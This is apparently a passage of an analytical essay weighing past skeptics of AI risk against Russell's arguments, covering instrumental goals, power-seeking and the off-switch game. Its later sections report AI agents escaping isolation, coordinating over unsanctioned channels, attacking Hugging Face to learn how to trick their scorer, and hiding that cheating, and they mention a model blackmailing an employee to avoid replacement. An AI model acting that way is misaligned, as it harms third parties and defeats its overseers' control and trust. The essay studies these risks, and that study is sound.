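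More recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, from later reinforcement learning, where it learns to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kosko might answer that reinforcement learning is old too, and Marvin Minsky did discuss it in the 1961 paper that Kosko's essay recommends. But if new combinations of old ideas can do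 this much, the age of the ideas was not a reason to expect little from them.

### Schank, Watson and the robot servant

Schank's main evidence was a wrong answer that IBM's program Watson gave on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. According to Schank, a human opponent said that Eyser was missing an arm, and Watson then answered "What is a leg?" and lost because it didn't say the leg was missing. Schank wrote that Watson knew the names of body parts but did not know what an oddity is.

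He had the gist right, but the opponent, Ken Jennings, said that Eyser had only one hand, and Watson won the match easily despite losing the clue. Schank's claim that "Watson depends on Google" is wrong. IBM kept Watson off the internet during the game, and the program searched documents stored on its own machines. The error doesn't weaken his argument much, because his point that searching text is not thinking applies to IBM's search as much as to Google's.

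Schank went wrong in generalizing from one program to a whole method. He wrote that number crunching "can only get you so far" because intelligence requires knowing why things happen, what emotions they stir up and what consequences an action might have. He expected Watson to fail if asked why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. A language model in 2026 can answer that question sensibly because of statistics on a huge scale, the approach Schank disliked, and nobody had to index stories for it by hand.

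Schank also proposed a better test than the quiz show. A useful household robot would have to understand "Robot, you overcooked that again" and "Robot, the kids hated that song you sang them." Neither is phrased as a request. The listener has to work out what "that" is, notice that "again" refers to an earlier complaint, and realize the speaker wants something done differently next time. He thought this would require a deep understanding of human interaction and that nobody was anywhere near it. Language models now handle such sentences routinely.

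Schank's test also required the servant to find its way around the house without breaking things, and his prediction has held up better on that part. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders in late 2025 for NEO, a humanoid costing about $20,000, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot had not yet learned. Conversation turned out to be easier for machines than housework, though Schank had written in his 2014 answer for Edge that people would never have a friendly household robot for deep, meaningful conversations. He had just judged a contest in which programs tried to pass for human, and it took him maybe 30 seconds to tell the programs from the people.

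Schank remained skeptical. When IBM claimed in its advertising that Watson had identified passing time and fading love as the themes of Bob Dylan's songs, he accused the company of fraud, arguing that anyone who remembered the 1960s knew this was wrong. He died in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out.

### What the machines did next

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they take a human, was doubling about every five months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

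The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

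Even if Claude understands nothing and merely approximates a function, it has helped to settle a question that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. A machine's lack of understanding therefore no longer lets anyone predict what it will be unable to do, as Schank's argument required. But a computer can check a proof, unlike a dinner, so this success is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

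Krauss ended his 2015 essay by wondering when the first machine would win a Nobel Prize, but by July 2025 he sounded less curious. Blaze News' *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent "at this point" and that artificial general intelligence was a long way off. He thought most chatbots beautifully regurgitate what they find online, and he worried about jobs and about wealth collecting in a few companies. Within sixteen months the remark about regurgitation looked wrong, since nobody had put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis online for a model to repeat. His claim about artificial general intelligence is harder to judge, because people disagree about what would count, and a machine that can do mathematics but needs help with household tasks might not qualify.

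### Moonshine

Russell answered confident forecasts by saying that the gap between calling something impossible and achieving it may sometimes be hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested it might be. His example came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilárd thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons.

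One case is enough to refute the claim that a technology must be far off if a leading expert dismisses it. But it can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, and Russell picked this one because it failed so spectacularly. People rarely tell stories about experts who correctly called something impossible. The gap of only hours is also a little misleading, because it measures the time to an idea. Szilárd did not demonstrate the uranium reaction that made the idea practical until March 1939, more than five years later. Russell conceded that none of this proves AI will end the world.

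Lanier had made the opposite point in the talk that Russell was answering. He argued that accelerating doesn't mean you will arrive soon if you don't know the terrain or even where the goal is. This is an equally good objection to predicting a date for superintelligence from a rising curve and to Krauss's 120 years, since both assume that we know what the goal is and how far away it is.

Russell's better argument does not depend on a forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed his colleagues and found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about dates. Bostrom had asked leading researchers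 about the outcome, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was worried anyway. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should be based on data, and that time would tell who was right about the rest.

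The comparison with climate is imperfect. Greenhouse gases build up, so delay does harm that scientists can estimate, whereas someone who set out in 1985 to make AI safe would probably have spent the decade on expert systems, the hand-written rule programs then in fashion. Early work is useful only if it still applies after the technology changes. Some of it plausibly does, such as work on the problem of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. Dafoe and Russell trace that problem to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and it doesn't depend on whether the machine is an expert system or a Transformer.

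## Could a capable machine with no needs or malice still be dangerous?

Schank, Kosko and Krauss each gave another reason not to worry. If sound, any one of these reasons would hold however fast AI improved, even for a machine that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Schank wrote that computers have no needs. Kosko doubted that a lot of arithmetic would wake up and take over the world. Krauss thought people would stay in control because they set the machines up and can stop using them.

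### Needs and awakenings

Schank, writing about household robots, said that human servants are sometimes annoying because they are people with needs, and that nobody would have a reason to build a robot that could chat up the other servants and form a union. This is a good reply to films in which robots resent their work, but not to Russell, because the paper-clip machine in his Edge essay would use people as raw material even though it didn't resent them.

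Kosko was responding to the film in which a computer becomes conscious. He wrote that the algorithms are mostly additions and multiplications, and he thought it unlikely that they would "wake up" and seize control. But a machine could take over without becoming conscious, just as a chess program can win without knowing that it is playing. We also can't judge much about a machine's danger from its arithmetic, since the same operations can run a payroll or guide a missile.

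In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell listed an argument similar to Kosko's among those that "hardly merit refutation". The argument is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no worry either. Russell didn't refute it, but one can reply that a calculator shows its answer and stops, whereas the systems he worries about choose actions to bring about an outcome.

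### Goals that serve other goals

A machine without needs can still have instrumental goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off, even if it doesn't mind being off. Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains this to friends, but adults at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him about it.

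Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave a fuller version of the argument in MIRI's reply to the Edge conversation about Lanier's talk. The psychologist Steven Pinker had commented there that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Muehlhauser answered that a clever robot would not want to depose its masters for its own sake, but could have reason to do so in pursuit of another goal. If its only aim were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, it would have a reason to acquire every computer it could and to improve its own methods, because both would help it produce more digits. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would produce fewer digits, and to remove people who might interfere. Muehlhauser thought the same would be true of almost any goal.

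Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, often made Pinker's point in terms of emotions, saying that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless we built one in. Russell replied in 2019 that they would have it anyway, as a subgoal of any objective we do build in. This is true of most useful tasks, which are easier to finish if the machine keeps running. It isn't true of every objective, since a machine whose objective is to be off by midnight has no reason to resist being switched off, but few people would want such a machine.

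Krauss hoped that intelligence would bring better motives. He told Big Think that an intelligent machine would learn from experience as living things do, so he found it hard to believe that it would lack traits like empathy. Russell's counterexample is a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. Even Pinker agrees with Russell on this, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He adds that anyone who depends on how others treat them, and has to persuade them, can't get away with claiming that only their own interests count. That is a reason to expect decency among rough equals, but it gives less reason to expect it from a machine that no longer needs our cooperation.

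### From useful to catastrophic

A machine won't necessarily seize power just because power is useful. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk move without enough support from the claim that power would help with most goals to the claim that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and then to the claim that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that machines will care so little about such things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve their goals.

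Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the fear with a theorem in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can shut down for good or settle in one of three other states. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of these four outcomes, so most possible machines would avoid it. Thorstad replies by imagining a "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has nine states, it contains the best outcome in three quarters of the rankings, so by the same reasoning most machines would enter Dreamland and stay there. One could object that a clever machine would treat all nine states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what machines will do by counting states.

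Thorstad also doubts that a machine could easily have ranked its options in any other order. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. Giving that person the further options of blackmail and murder doesn't make a crime more likely. The danger depends on how the machine learns its values, and Thorstad thinks language models are a good sign in this respect. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors to speed up the trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

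Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had replied to an earlier paper of Thorstad's and to similar doubts from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney considers a machine that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown. He counts a position as more powerful if it lets the machine bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. Under several definitions of this kind, a machine with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. The trouble is that many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the machine must choose between two positions:

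- In the "veto" position, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- In the "boost" position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

A machine that scores one outcome 0 and the rest 1 gets 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. A machine that scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0 gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. The first machine does better with the veto and the second with the boost, so knowing that both seek power doesn't tell us which position either will choose.

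Both machines would get the full score of 1 if they could simply pick the outcome. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive when a machine has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It is much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to that and trying is risky. He is unsure how hard alignment will be, but he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is fair, though the actual chance depends on what training produces and can't be determined from his proofs or Thorstad's objections.

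### "We sever it"

Of the three skeptics, Krauss came closest to addressing Russell's argument, because he wrote about control. He argued that we already let elevators and autopilots guide us without losing control, because we create the conditions and the initial algorithms. He compared a computer to a helpful partner. Any partnership, he wrote, requires some trust and some loss of control, and if the losses outweigh the benefits, "we sever it", whether the partner is human or machine.

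Creating the initial algorithms gives people less control than Krauss suggests. King Midas chose his own wish, and somebody chose the paper-clip machine's objective, but neither got the result they wanted. With a trained network, people write the learning procedure but not the behavior that results.

The power to end the partnership is a better safeguard, and for nearly every machine in 2015 it was enough. Russell calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. We can't rely on the switch, he writes, any more than we can beat the Go champion program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His argument is convincing for a machine that is far more capable than we are and acts to keep itself running. It doesn't establish how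 capable a machine has to be before the switch stops working, or whether someone could build one that doesn't resist being switched off.

Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which addresses the second question. In the paper's model, a robot has a plan that may be good or bad for a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

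Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it waits for a person who knows whether the plan is good, it gets +10 when the plan is good and 0 when the plan is bad, because the person switches it off. Waiting is therefore worth 6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it is certain that the plan is worth +10, both choices are worth 10, and it gains nothing by deferring.

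People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice equally often with good plans and bad ones. In this example the robot should then defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects its own plan to be bad:

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
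| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any errors at all |

Sometimes the robot would be right to override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will override an adult in the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes a robot that is too certain and regards the human as irrational. Designers can't solve this overconfidence by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless.

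Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The original game also has only one round, and the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. If it had another way to learn, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

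A more basic criticism is that the game assumes a robot whose objective is the person's good, and building such a robot is most of the problem. A robot with a fixed objective that scores the plan at +10 would lose 10 whenever someone pressed the switch, so it would have a reason to disable the switch. Muehlhauser noted in 2014 that a machine might accept changes from someone it strongly trusted to improve on its own judgment, but he didn't think a superhuman machine would trust humans that much. The off-switch game shows what that trust would require. Krauss is right that we can sever the partnership if we have built a machine that allows it.

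Krauss thought nuclear weapons called for particular caution. But he argued that with enough redundancies and safeguards, decisions by machines, even in war, need not be worse than decisions by people. This is plausible if the safeguards fail independently. If two checks each miss one error in a hundred, together they miss one in 10,000. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors, and ending a partnership with machines can't recall missiles that have already been launched. Pinker similarly trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell answered that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things might fail and preventing it, and that the same advanced societies had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

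### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, and some of them attacked a real company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

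Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. In their recorded reasoning, the most common motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into Hugging Face. It was an instrumental goal that arose from an ordinary objective and an obstacle.

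This is uncomfortably close to Schank's union. As he predicted, nobody set out to build agents that would organize. The ability to write and use tools, along with a shared problem, was enough for them to organize. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

The agents also showed no general instinct for survival. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, some deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer. This fits Omohundro's argument, in which staying on is only a means to an agent's other goals. It fits less well with the idea that each agent was maximizing its own score, because some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

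Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o looks less reassuring after July. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, so a model's ability to explain what it shouldn't do is weak evidence that it won't do it. But the incident was much less serious than the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad asks for evidence of, since the agents were trying to get a passing grade. They tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings don't let anyone calculate a probability of extinction.

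The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, studied mainly one week of activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they said were often unreliable. Their scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. But Greenblatt reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. Krauss's remedy works only if people know in time that there is something to sever. He had told Big Think that the dangers of AI come mostly from people who overrate their machines and don't monitor them enough. He was right about the monitoring, but OpenAI's isolation failed because the agents could do more than the company had allowed for.

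Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, offer a different interpretation of the incident and of the tests in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid replacement. They argue that a truly general intelligence would ask what a command was for when following it led somewhere absurd, whereas language models only continue a plot that is already under way. They therefore attribute the apparent rebellion to a limit of the models' intelligence.

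Brooks had similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied in 2019 that such a machine may well understand them, but if its objective leaves them out, they are not problems for the machine. Archer and Suhendra agree that these systems pose risks, and they may be right about what should be called general intelligence, but Hugging Face suffered a break-in either way. One of the investigators was more alarmed than they were, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

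### The doubters of 2026

Several of the dismissals of AI risk that Russell answered in 2019 were weak. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but still depend on us for their survival.

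Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a much better case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years, and people and organizations generally change more slowly than software. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Aligning one company's model doesn't protect anyone from the others, so they treat alignment as only one of many defenses. They consider society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these.

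The slowness of institutions is a weaker protection against machines that don't ask permission. A drug company waits for the regulator's approval, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July didn't wait for permission. Even so, taking over the world would require far more than breaking into a company's computers. Besides limiting the damage, resilience might also give machines less reason to seek power, if Tarsney is right that power is most worth seeking for a machine with a good chance of getting nearly all of it.

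Unlike Schank's remark about needs, this skepticism depends on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless some future discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself by automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.
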